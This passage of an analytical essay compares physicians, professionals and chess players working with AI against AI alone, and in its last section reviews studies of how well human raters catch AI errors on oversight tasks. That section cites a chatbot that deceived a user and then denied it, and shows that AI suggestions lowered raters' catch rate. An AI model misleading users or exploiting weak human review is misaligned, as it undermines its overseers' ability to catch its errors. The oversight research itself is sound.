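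A related trial by the same group had a different result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about what to do for a patient, such as how to follow up a lung nodule found by accident. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, about the same as GPT-4 alone (43.7%) and higher than physicians without it (35.7%). Expert panels wrote the scoring rubrics for the five cases and included every answer they thought reasonable, so 43% is not a failing grade.

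One reason for the difference is that GPT-4 had a much smaller lead here, so physicians had less to lose by overriding it. The scoring may matter more. It gave credit for every reasonable point and deducted nothing for wrong ones, so physicians could add the AI's suggestions to their own without choosing between them, and overriding the AI could do little damage. Goh and colleagues also warn that longer answers may have scored better simply for being longer. Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes more on each case.

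In the latest and most informative of these trials, *From tool to teammate* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the cases and scoring of the diagnostic trial but changed how physicians worked with the model. They gave a version of GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise both. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's opinion before answering and averaged 85%. The other 43 averaged 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% after revising their answers.

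The abstract reports 90% for AI alone, not statistically different from physicians with AI. But the 90% is a rounded median, while the physicians' figures are means. The mean for AI alone was 87%, so physicians who saw the AI's opinion first came within about two points of it. That comparison used only 30 AI answers, too few to show that the two are equal.

A shortfall this small suggests that physicians can use good advice without losing much of its benefit. The AI alone and the unaided physicians both scored about the same as in the earlier trial, so a better model can't explain the improvement. Some of it may come from the physicians' experience with AI, since 39% used generative AI every week, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. The group that revised its answers also got a second look at each case, which might have helped a little even without AI. After physicians saw the AI's view,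 their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

When physicians entered their own diagnoses first, the model tended to repeat them. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. This repetition makes the AI a poor second opinion, and a physician who mistakes it for confirmation may be worse off than one who never consulted the AI.

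The gap between AI alone and physicians using AI is larger for rare diseases. *RareLens* (2026) tested a language model built for such diseases and counted a case as a success only if it was handled correctly from start to finish. The model alone succeeded in 21.3% of cases, physicians using it in 10.0%, and unaided physicians in 0.8%. One way to compare these trials is by how much of the AI's lead over unaided physicians was closed when physicians used the AI.

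| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, standard GPT-4 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Diagnosis, customised GPT-4, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Diagnosis, customised GPT-4, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Management, standard GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Rare diseases, RareLens | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% | 45% |

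The share varies widely, from 11% to 91%, although in the JAMA argument it is almost a law. Complementarity would require a share above 100%, which none of these trials showed. A wider review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), similarly found that clinicians with AI did not consistently beat AI alone in studies with all three arms, but it describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

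There are exceptions. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, from the trade publication HealthManagement.org, reports on a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups combining human and AI diagnoses beat both physicians and AI systems on more than 2,100 written cases. In that study, though, a formula pooled diagnoses that people and models had made separately, and no physician saw the AI's answer and decided whether to overrule it. The result therefore supports using physicians' opinions but provides little evidence on whether physicians should make the final decision.

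### Beating physicians is a different result

Much of the evidence in the JAMA article compares AI with physicians who had no AI. So does a widely reported study of emergency patients by Brodeur and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026. They gave an OpenAI reasoning model from the o1 series the text of real patients' records from a Boston hospital's emergency department at three points: on arrival, after the first examination by a doctor, and on admission. Two experienced physicians worked from the same records. Other physicians then graded the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model. The model did better than the two physicians, and its lead was largest on arrival, when the records contained the least information.

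This is better evidence than a polished exam case because nobody had tidied the records, but it doesn't show that the model would beat those two physicians if they had used it. In the management trial, GPT-4 scored 8 points higher than unaided physicians but less than one point higher than physicians who used it. In the trial of the customised model, the lead was 12 points over unaided physicians and two points over those who used the model. Someone who saw only the comparisons with unaided physicians would badly overestimate what a hospital would gain by removing the physician.

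Brodeur and colleagues also ran their model on the management cases from the earlier trial, and it scored about twice as high as the physicians who had used GPT-4. AI alone therefore outscored physicians with AI, but the comparison was unfair because the physicians had an older, weaker model.

### Law and finance

Outside medicine, few experiments compare professionals alone, AI alone, and professionals using AI, and the closest one in law used students. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, gave law school exams to students with and without GPT-4, then tested GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 helped students on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. Weak students improved a great deal with it, while the best students did worse.

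GPT-4's results on its own depended on the prompt. With basic prompts, it performed like a mediocre student and did worse than the average student who used it. With the best prompts, it outperformed the average student, even one who had access to it. An "AI alone" score always partly reflects the work of whoever wrote the prompt, often a researcher with time to experiment.

*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that an AI model forecast stock returns more accurately, and with far fewer extreme errors, when professional analysts' forecasts were added to its inputs. Without those forecasts, the model used company disclosures, industry trends and economic data, and it already beat most analysts. The analysts kept an advantage where knowledge of the particular company mattered most, for example with firms in financial distress or firms whose value lay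 in intangible assets such as brands and patents.

That last finding is relevant to rare disasters, since avoiding a ruinous forecast is worth more to an investor than a slightly better average. But the analysts in this study only supplied forecasts, and the model weighted them, so the analysts were not humans in the loop. The model could discount a mistaken forecast, which it could not have done with a mistaken veto. The study is good evidence that professionals have information that a model lacks, and it gives a reason to collect that information before a decision is made instead of asking professionals to correct the decision afterwards.

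### Overrides in hiring and bail

Laboratory studies do not settle whether people do better at work, where they know the job and face the consequences of their decisions. Records of people overriding algorithms in real jobs help answer this, though those algorithms are far simpler than a language model.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test sorted applicants into green, yellow and red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer. Managers who made exceptions more often, for instance by hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available, hired workers who left sooner. If the managers had been acting on good private information about applicants, their exceptions should have turned out better.

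Hoffman, Kahn and Li found no sign that the exceptions produced more productive workers. Those managers may still have been looking for something other than loyalty, such as a quality the researchers couldn't measure, and a firm that cares about that quality might reasonably accept shorter tenures.

Bail is harder to study because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to compare each judge's decisions with what the algorithm would have achieved. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random.

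The other 10% beat the algorithm. They appear to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to have reacted less to dramatic recent events. Taking the power to override away from every judge would improve most decisions but lose the contribution of the judges who used it well. Letting only the good judges override would be better than letting all or none of them do so, but the court would have to identify them from their records, and a judge who rarely overrides may need years to build up an informative one. A hospital has the same problem when deciding which of its radiologists to trust when they disagree with the software.

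Both field studies agree with the average laboratory result, which makes that result harder to attribute to artificial conditions. They also show why it is risky to generalize about what humans add. In the bail study, the human contribution was negative for nine in ten judges and positive for the rest.

### How the studies' design affects the result

Most of the medical trials used written cases in which someone had already talked to the patient, examined them, ordered the first tests and left out whatever seemed irrelevant. This favours AI alone, because physicians do much of their useful work before the case is written down. Written cases can also leave out information that only the physician would have. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, for example, radiologists became more accurate when they could see the patient's clinical history. The emergency study and the 461 patient visits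 cited by Emanuel and Baker-Butler are less open to this objection.

The AI-alone arm usually receives the whole case and a carefully written prompt, while physicians with a chatbot type in whatever they think of. This difference also favours AI alone, and it has been a popular explanation for the poor result in the 2024 diagnostic trial. Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) examined that explanation in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*. Some physicians pasted in the full case, some pasted parts of it, some wrote a summary, and some used the chatbot like a search engine. None of these approaches was associated with clearly better scores. The study had so few physicians in each group that it could have missed a moderate effect, but the result suggests that the way physicians entered the case was not the main problem. In the later trial, every physician was supposed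 to paste in the full case, and the AI-alone answers came from those same sessions, so both arms had essentially the same prompt. The gap between AI alone and physicians with AI nearly closed, though the new instructions to the model may have contributed more to this than the pasting did.

Another weakness of these studies is that participants had little chance to practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical study, people completed about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice beforehand and no feedback on their answers. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback. Human–AI teams did somewhat better in those conditions, with an estimated g of +0.12 compared with −0.17 without feedback, although neither figure was clearly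 different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, which was associated with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain these results.

Lack of practice therefore probably makes the teams look worse than they need to. In the few studies with data on individual tasks, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better AI when they had useful signals to learn from. But a physician who learns to follow the AI every time will only match its score, so this kind of practice removes the harm done by review without adding any benefit. To beat the AI, the physician has to learn which of its answers to reject. That requires feedback on its errors, which become rarer as it improves. Feedback in medicine is also often late or missing, since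 a patient who was wrongly sent home may go to another hospital.

Scoring and incentives also favor AI alone in some trials. In the diagnostic trials, blank answers earned no points. Physicians had an hour for up to six cases, which gave them good reason to be brief, whereas a language model fills in every box. Some of the model's lead may therefore come from completeness, which matters less in patient care than in the scoring. The physicians also received a fixed payment, so carelessly overriding the AI did not reduce their pay.

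Any study of GPT-4 understates what AI alone can do now, but a physician using a current model also gets better advice, so both scores should rise. The two meta-analyses provide only weak evidence on whether the gap between them is growing. The average loss was no smaller with generative AI than with the older systems, but the confidence intervals overlap and the tasks were different.

The last design feature matters most for deciding whether to keep a human in the loop. In the three GPT-4 trials, physicians wrote their own answers with AI available, rather than approving, changing or rejecting a finished AI answer. Physicians working this way can do badly by not using the AI or by leaving out something it suggested. If they reviewed the AI's answer instead, they would keep whatever they left alone and might lose much less of its accuracy, in which case these trials underestimate how well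 review works. However, reviewers may also be less likely to notice when a complete and plausible answer is wrong, and trials that plant errors in the AI's advice are a better test of that. To measure both effects together, researchers would have to give physicians the AI's finished answers, right and wrong in realistic proportions, and count every change they made.

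## What happened to human and engine teams in chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that outplay them, and different parts of that record support opposite conclusions. Emanuel and his co-authors cite chess as a precedent for medicine. For years, other writers cited it to argue that a person and a machine together would beat any machine.

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in a six-game match. Kasparov responded by proposing a form of chess in which both players could use a computer, and in June 1998 he tried it against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had an hour per game and could consult the program Fritz 5. In two of the six games they could also search a database of past games. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, so the computers probably narrowed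 the gap by catching tactical mistakes, though six games are too few to be sure.

Chess players call a chess-playing program an engine, and a player or team that uses engines to help choose moves a centaur. From 2005 to 2008, centaurs competed in eight online tournaments, the PAL/CSS series, under "freestyle" rules that allowed any engine, any computer and any number of helpers. Grandmasters entered the first tournament, but Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs with ordinary club ratings, won it using three computers. In a 2010 essay, Kasparov concluded from their victory that a weak player with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

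The remark relies heavily on one tournament. An entry built on Hydra, a powerful chess computer, won the second event, and Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the leading engine Rybka, won two of the next four. Cramton and Stephen were weak chess players but, like Rajlich, experts at running engines. Nickel (2014) recalls in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that centaurs did better than engines overall in those years, most clearly when the centaurs knew their opponents in advance and could prepare.

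Tournament results don't show how good the moves were. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used the engine Stockfish 4 to analyse about 850 freestyle performances and as many by engines playing alone in the same years. An earlier version of the study had used Rybka to evaluate the moves, which may have favoured the many teams that played with Rybka's help. When performances were ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's, freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places, but their errors were slightly larger on average than those of the engines playing alone.

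The engines that did best on that second measure came from one series of matches and had more time to think than the freestyle teams, so the comparison was a little unfair to the teams. The two results are also compatible, because a team that usually finds the best move but occasionally makes a serious mistake would match the judge often and still have a high average error. Regan did not test this explanation, but later tournaments had many such mistakes.

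### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

By 2014 engines were much stronger, and a new tournament allowed a direct comparison between centaurs and engines playing alone. Thirty invited entrants each played all the others, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. In each round, an entrant could either play as a centaur, entering moves by hand, or let an engine play automatically, starting from a library of prepared opening moves. Nickel, the tournament director, reported that after 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led engines by 53.5 points to 42.5 in their 96 games against each other, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses.

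This is a modest lead. Two equally strong sides would, by luck, produce a split at least as uneven in 37 decisive games about one time in ten. The centaurs also had White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so if they had played each colour equally often, they would have scored about 54% overall, not 56%. Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from exploiting a good opening and almost vanished without one.

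Nickel also gives results for each engine, from which the centaurs' scores follow.

| Engine playing alone | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Centaurs' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| All | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

The human and engine teams only broke even against Cryptic, a private engine that two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on unusually powerful computers. Nearly all their lead came from games against Stockfish and Houdini, which anyone could obtain. They played only thirty games against Cryptic, but the results suggest that the human's value depended on how well equipped the opposing machine was.

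The team Intagrand won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20.5 points from 29 games, one point more than Maximus (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (Ang, 2014) describes Intagrand as a team of four that included Nelson Hernandez, a specialist in opening books and game databases. Maximus was Alvin Alcala, who competed by himself.

Much of the human contribution came before the game, when players prepared openings and looked for weaknesses in the engine they expected to face. During the game, they decided which positions to spend more time on, compared engines that disagreed, and chose between moves that the engines rated as equal. Nickel also credits them with a better sense of which long-term plans were promising. Most of these contributions are decisions about how to use an engine, and few require a person to overrule it based on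 their own calculation.

A game between William Fuller and Erdogan Günes shows the difference. On his 34th move Günes, playing Black, could simplify into an even endgame or continue his attack with a queen check. Several engines rated both as draws. Günes trusted them and simplified, but the check would have won through a rook sacrifice whose benefit appears only about ten moves later. In later tests on an ordinary four-core computer, Stockfish needed three minutes to find the check, and Houdini took 80 minutes to rate it even slightly higher. But once someone entered the check and the next few obvious moves, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute.

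Günes relied too much on the engines' first evaluation, a form of automation bias. To find the sacrifice, he only had to suspect that the attack deserved a closer look and direct the engine to it. Fuller, his opponent, had noticed the winning check in Komodo's analysis while waiting for him to move.

People also made mistakes that no engine would make. They lost time operating their software, while an engine playing alone could use every second, including its opponent's thinking time. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014) lists five games in which a mishap clearly changed the result, three of them through a mouse slip or a wrongly entered move. In ten others, a mishap or an abrupt resignation may have affected the result. Molina, who played in the tournament, thought the other reports had overlooked the effect of these mishaps on the standings.

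A mouse slip replaces a right move with a wrong one even when the player agrees with the engine. It raises the false override rate in the formula for the net effect of review, though the player's judgment was not at fault. A doctor who accepts an AI's recommended dose but types it incorrectly makes the same kind of error, and training doctors to trust the AI more would not prevent it.

### Had engines overtaken the teams by 2017?

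The common claim that engines had surpassed the best teams by 2017 probably comes from the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament held that year with $20,000 in prizes. Zor, an engine entry, finished first. The best centaur, a German player using the name Thomas A. Anderson, came third. The margins were tiny, so the reversal of the 2014 result is less clear than it looks.

The most detailed figures come from *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* by Molina, who wrote under his playing name, Ozymandias. He corrected some results that mouse slips or lost connections had distorted, then calculated performance ratings after 20 rounds. Zor had three wins and 17 draws, for a rating of 2600. Anderson had two wins and 18 draws, for a rating of 2589. In chess's Elo system, an 11-point difference means the stronger side should score about 51.6%, and 20 games are far too few to detect so small an advantage.

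Zor had also been lucky with its opponents. By the twelfth round, when it already had its three wins, it was the only leading entry to have faced two opponents rated more than 200 points lower. One of them repeated a losing line that another of Zor's opponents had played four rounds earlier.

The final standings were closer still. In *$20,000 ICUC*, an online discussion of the tournament, Ozymandias wrote that another engine entry, Soloman, tied for first place, and Anderson wrote that only the tie-break had left him third. If both are right, the top three finished with equal points. The tie-break depended on how the players' opponents had done, and Anderson complained that he was penalized because his first-round opponent quit straight after their game.

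Some entrants switched between playing as centaurs and leaving the game to an engine, and Ozymandias rated their results separately. Of the nine who played at least four games each way, four did better as centaurs and five with the engine alone, and the average difference between the two ratings was almost exactly zero. Each rating depends on only a few games, and Ozymandias had to correct several games that the organisers had recorded under the wrong mode. Still, comparing players with themselves removes most differences in equipment and opening books, and it gives no sign that either way of playing was better.

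Most participants who discussed the question said the centaurs' advantage was disappearing. Ozymandias thought that centaurs still played better than engines, but he called the gap between the best of each "negligible" and said that playing as a centaur was more about style than strength. Jef Kaan credited his wins to his own opening book and to choosing, from several good engine moves, the one most likely to lead to an attack. Ozymandias replied that the opponent's prepared opening moves had been poor in both of the games he had in mind. Patrik Schoupal, one of the highest-placed centaurs, was the most pessimistic. He wrote that engines could now draw by themselves and that no human could suggest anything they did not already see.

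In 2017 Kasparov still said that a human and engine team with the right operator could beat the best machines. The tournament doesn't settle whether he was right, because it shows that engines had caught up with the best teams but not that they had surpassed them. Engines were clearly gaining on the teams, though, and have improved a great deal since.

Even an engine entry involved some human work, since its owner usually chose the hardware and prepared the opening book. Thomas Zipproth, who built one such book, observed that most decisive games in 2017 came from errors in a book or from a few weak entrants. By then, people could make much of their contribution before the game started, so engine players could benefit from it too.

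### Correspondence chess up to 2026

In correspondence chess, players have days or weeks for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. Because all the top players use them, its tournaments show whether one person with an engine can still outplay another, but not whether a human and engine team outplays an engine alone.

Decisive games used to be common in correspondence chess. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd, which ran from 2020 to 2022, with two wins and 14 draws, and neither win depended much on the play. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) attributes one to an opponent's clerical error, and the other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Leaving those aside, the article counts one ordinary decisive result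 among the other 120 games.

The 33rd World Correspondence Chess Championship ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins, all due to the sudden death of one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Ten players shared the title. Wins have also become rare in lower-level events. In a US Chess forum thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, one player recalled an event with 54 draws and one decisive game.

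The most recent result comes from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that players can't rely on memorised openings. A World Cup final in this variant ran from August 2022 to June 2026, according to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026). The seven players met each other twice, and the organisers still needed an additional tie-break, which favoured the lower-rated player. Removing prepared openings evidently did not restore a clear winner.

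In the 2017 discussion, Hernandez gave the simplest explanation for the draws. If perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, which most experts believe but nobody has proved, then a player can win only if the opponent makes a serious mistake. Good engines on good hardware rarely make one. To win, a person must therefore find a mistake that the opponent's engine has missed.

Edwards used to find strong moves that engines had missed. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he describes a game from 2017 that he won with a bishop move prepared before play began. People and engines had overlooked the move because it at first appeared to lose a piece, but deeper computer analysis confirmed that it was strong. He thinks newer engines, which evaluate positions with neural networks, have made such discoveries much harder. He suggests that people's main remaining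 hope may be slow manoeuvring in positions with locked pawns, because the benefit can lie too far ahead for an engine to detect.

Edwards's example is a game from the 32nd championship in which he spent dozens of moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance one pawn. He believed he could win by forcing it further, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, after which a player can claim a draw. He tried another plan, and the game was drawn. The Spectator reports that he spent thousands of hours trying and failing to win one game of the championship. Edwards may be right that people still understand something about such positions that engines miss, but a draw is weak evidence for it.

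### How far the comparison with professional work goes

Edwards regards correspondence chess as an early warning for doctors, lawyers and accountants. Chess provides little support for the stronger conclusion that the JAMA argument draws from it, that adding a person to a superior machine makes the result worse. In 2017 the humans in the best centaur teams were far weaker than their engines, yet the teams did about as well as engines playing alone. The humans had evidently learned to leave most of the engine's good moves unchanged.

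Physicians may find it harder to work with a superior machine than freestyle chess players did. Freestyle players chose to work with engines in their free time, many had done so for years, and they could see how well they had done after every game. Some human and engine teams also finished near the bottom in 2017, perhaps because of weaker computers or poor preparation. The record therefore shows that a person can work with a superior machine without doing measurable harm, but not that an average professional will.

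Draws make the harm hard to measure. Hernandez distinguishes a less efficient move, which leaves the outcome unchanged, from an inferior one, which turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. A centaur could replace the engine's best move with a less efficient one twenty times in a game, or correct twenty such moves by the engine, and draw either way. When nine games in ten are drawn, tournament scores provide almost no information about the catch rate or the false override rate.

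Measuring those rates would require a record of the engine's top-ranked move and the move the person played, with a stronger engine to judge both. Regan's study comes closest, but it has only the moves the teams played. In medicine, small mistakes are more likely to affect the result. A slightly wrong insulin dose can leave a patient slightly worse off, whereas the smallest possible loss in chess is half a point.

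Chess also has fixed rules, so an engine that plays well this year will face the same game next year, whereas a medical AI may encounter new drugs, new diseases or a hospital with different patients. Chess players agree on what counts as winning, but two patients with the same tumour may reasonably want different treatments, and a lawyer's client may prefer a quick settlement to a larger award. Supplying those preferences is a human role that has no equivalent in chess.

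Both players can see the whole board, so a person can't tell the engine anything hidden about the position, but can contribute knowledge of the opponent. Nickel's centaurs targeted known weaknesses in rival engines, and Edwards chose his opening against Osipov partly because Osipov had played it inaccurately before. This knowledge was still useful when human calculation could add little. People could keep this kind of advantage for longer in a clinic, where much of the relevant information never reaches the software.

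The last difference is the supply of test games. Ozymandias could check one opening against more than half a million engine games from a single year, and endgame databases give the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces. This makes it easy to show that an engine is better and to learn which of its moves to question. A hospital can't treat the same patient repeatedly to compare results, so it will have more trouble learning when to defer to the machine and proving that doing so is justified.

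The chess record still helps show where to put people. The best teams gained most from preparing the engine's starting point and directing its search. Like the stock-forecasting study, this is a reason to use people's knowledge before the AI answers. A physician could also direct the search by requesting another analysis. Kasparov's point about process also holds up, as long as "weak player" doesn't mean an untrained one. Skill at a task is different from skill at using a machine for it, so an organisation that picks its reviewers by professional seniority alone may pick the wrong people.

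Any advantage a team has over its machine needs regular retesting because engines keep improving. For part of the time between the amateurs' victory in 2005 and the near-tie in 2017, people who cited centaurs as proof of lasting human value were relying on results from outdated engines. An ordinary phone can now run an engine that would beat every one Cramton and Stephen used.

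## Whether people and AI make different mistakes

A reviewer who is less accurate than an AI can still improve its work if they are right on some of the cases it gets wrong and know which cases those are. Two reviewers with the same overall accuracy can correct very different numbers of the AI's errors. Suppose an AI classifies 100 thyroid nodules as benign or suspicious and gets 80 right, while an endocrinologist who has not seen its answers gets 70 right. The endocrinologist could be right on anywhere from none to all of the 20 nodules the AI got wrong.

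| Outcome, out of 100 nodules | Low overlap | High overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 68 |
| Only the endocrinologist right | 14 | 2 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 18 |
| Right answers with a perfect selector | 94 | 82 |

The endocrinologist misjudges 30% of the nodules that the AI gets wrong if overlap is low, and 90% if it is high. The 30% equals the endocrinologist's error rate on all nodules, so in the low-overlap case their errors are independent. A perfect selector, who picks the right answer whenever either of them has it, would be 14 percentage points more accurate than the AI with low overlap but only 2 points more accurate with high overlap.

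Nobody always picks the right answer when the person and the AI disagree. Choosing by coin toss gives 75 right answers in both columns, fewer than the AI alone. To beat the AI, whoever settles the disagreements must choose correctly in more than 24 of 38 cases (63%) when overlap is low, or more than 12 of 14 (86%) when it is high. Low overlap therefore makes the possible gain larger and some gain easier to achieve.

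### How much the errors overlap

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the overlap between human and AI mistakes on 3,957 questions, many of them typical of AI supervision, such as whether a chatbot was deceiving its user or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. They hired 416 lay raters through the online platform Prolific and took the most common answer among three raters as a human committee's answer. These committees were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%.

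The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, while the reverse was true on 15.5%. Replacing all of Sonnet's answers with the committees' would therefore lower the score by 2.8 points, even though the committees were right on more than a third of the questions Sonnet got wrong. Picking the right answer whenever either of them had it would raise the score to 78.0%.

If the errors had been independent, the committees would have been right and Sonnet wrong on about 21.7% of the questions. People and AI evidently tend to fail on the same questions, with many exceptions. On one group of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused two that people accepted. On safe instructions, Sonnet was right in 15 of 16 disagreements, so people did better on the unsafe ones partly because they were more cautious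 in general.

Some of it may also come from the format of the questions. On questions about cultural knowledge, Sonnet sometimes marked several answers as true. In 119 of those cases, either people or Sonnet was right but not both, and people were right in 96 of them. But 93% of these questions had exactly one true answer, so raters who assumed this would have done well without knowing more about the culture than Sonnet did.

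The 12.7% figure is also specific to tasks that are hard for AI. Shi and colleagues looked for tests on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected two on which it scored about 96% because people would have almost nothing to correct. Committee results also overstate how accurate a single reviewer is. On the cultural questions, single raters were right 60.2% of the time and committees 71.0%.

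Professionals may share fewer of an AI's errors than lay raters do. Campagner and colleagues' clinical counts also show how often clinicians' first diagnoses, made without the AI, were right when the AI was wrong.

| Task | AI | Clinicians right on the AI's errors | AI alone | Perfect selector | Clinicians' final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | Real | 78% | 77.8% | 95.1% | 88.2% |
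| Colorectal lesions on video | Real | 52% | 72.9% | 87.0% | 80.2% |
| Knee lesions on MRI | Simulated | 73% | 80.2% | 94.6% | 77.3% |
| Heartbeat patterns on ECG | Simulated | 33% | 70.0% | 79.9% | 66.4% |

The clinicians reading ECGs shared two-thirds of the AI's errors, so they had relatively little to add. The radiologists reading knee scans could have scored 14 points above the AI if they had always picked the right answer when either they or the AI had it. They finished 3 points below the AI because they had difficulty choosing between the two answers. However, a simulated AI may not make errors on the same cases as a real one, so the studies with a real AI are better evidence of overlap. In both of those studies, the clinicians achieved about half or more of the possible gain over the AI.

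### Why the possible gain is hard to get

Shi and colleagues tried two ways of using AI to help raters. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers, with a short reason for each. In the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The published figures give the catch rate and false override rate for each method, treating the committee's answer as final.

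| Committee | Catch rate | False override rate | Committee's accuracy | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with Sonnet, no help | 36.7% | 23.7% | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Helped by Sonnet's suggestions | 20.6% | 16.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Compared with Gemini, no help | 36.2% | 22.4% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| Helped by Gemini's subtasks | 21.8% | 10.9% | 64.5% | 63.4% |

Both methods made people much less likely to be right where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so it would not have revealed this. With Sonnet's suggestions, the fall in the catch rate outweighed the fall in false overrides. With Gemini's subtasks, false overrides fell by half, and the committees finished about a point above the AI alone, which is a small amount of complementarity. But the most that a perfect selector could add to Gemini fell from 13.2 points to about 8.

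The list of suggestions often included the right answer. On one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's top-ranked suggestion was wrong but another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Raters couldn't see Sonnet's ranking and the suggestions appeared in random order, so the reasons Sonnet wrote for its top-ranked suggestion were probably more persuasive. In one case, a chatbot told a user that they were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which presumed that the user was male, and then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters called this deceptive, but two of the three who saw the suggestions did not.

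Part of the decline reflects poor advice. The assistants could not search the web, while the AI they were compared with could on two sets of questions. On one of these sets, Sonnet's suggestions lowered the committees' accuracy by 26.3 points. Shi and colleagues also ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random, so some of the difference may come from who the raters were.

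Routing avoids this loss of independence because people and AI answer separately before a rule chooses between their answers, usually by confidence. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with AI. Even when they used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination, routing scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of people or AI alone.

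That comparison is a little harsh, because nobody knows in advance which source will do better on a new set of questions. One simple rule was to pick the answer with more agreement behind it, either among three raters or among five attempts by Sonnet. Across all the questions set aside for testing, this rule was right 67.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for a perfect selector, so it captured less than a tenth of the possible gain.

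The rule failed mainly where the AI was consistently wrong. On unsafe household instructions, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that people got right, and the rule kept Sonnet's answer. Stated confidence was also only a moderate guide to whether an answer was right. Given one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 68% for Gemini's stated confidence and 64% for agreement among the human raters.

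An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found an even smaller gain. It paired lay raters with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. The AI alone answered 68.9% of the 952 test questions correctly, and the best routing rules raised that to 69.3%. The gain is about four questions, far too few to distinguish from chance.

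People had less to contribute in that study because they were right only 49.9% of the time. They caught an AI error on 8.9% of the questions, but they were wrong where the AI was right on about 28%. Sending questions to people without a good sign that the AI was wrong would therefore do far more harm than good. GPT-5-mini's confidence was not a good sign, because it was often about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. On the deception questions, no measure of confidence worked better than chance. The rules left between 93% and 99% of all questions to the AI.

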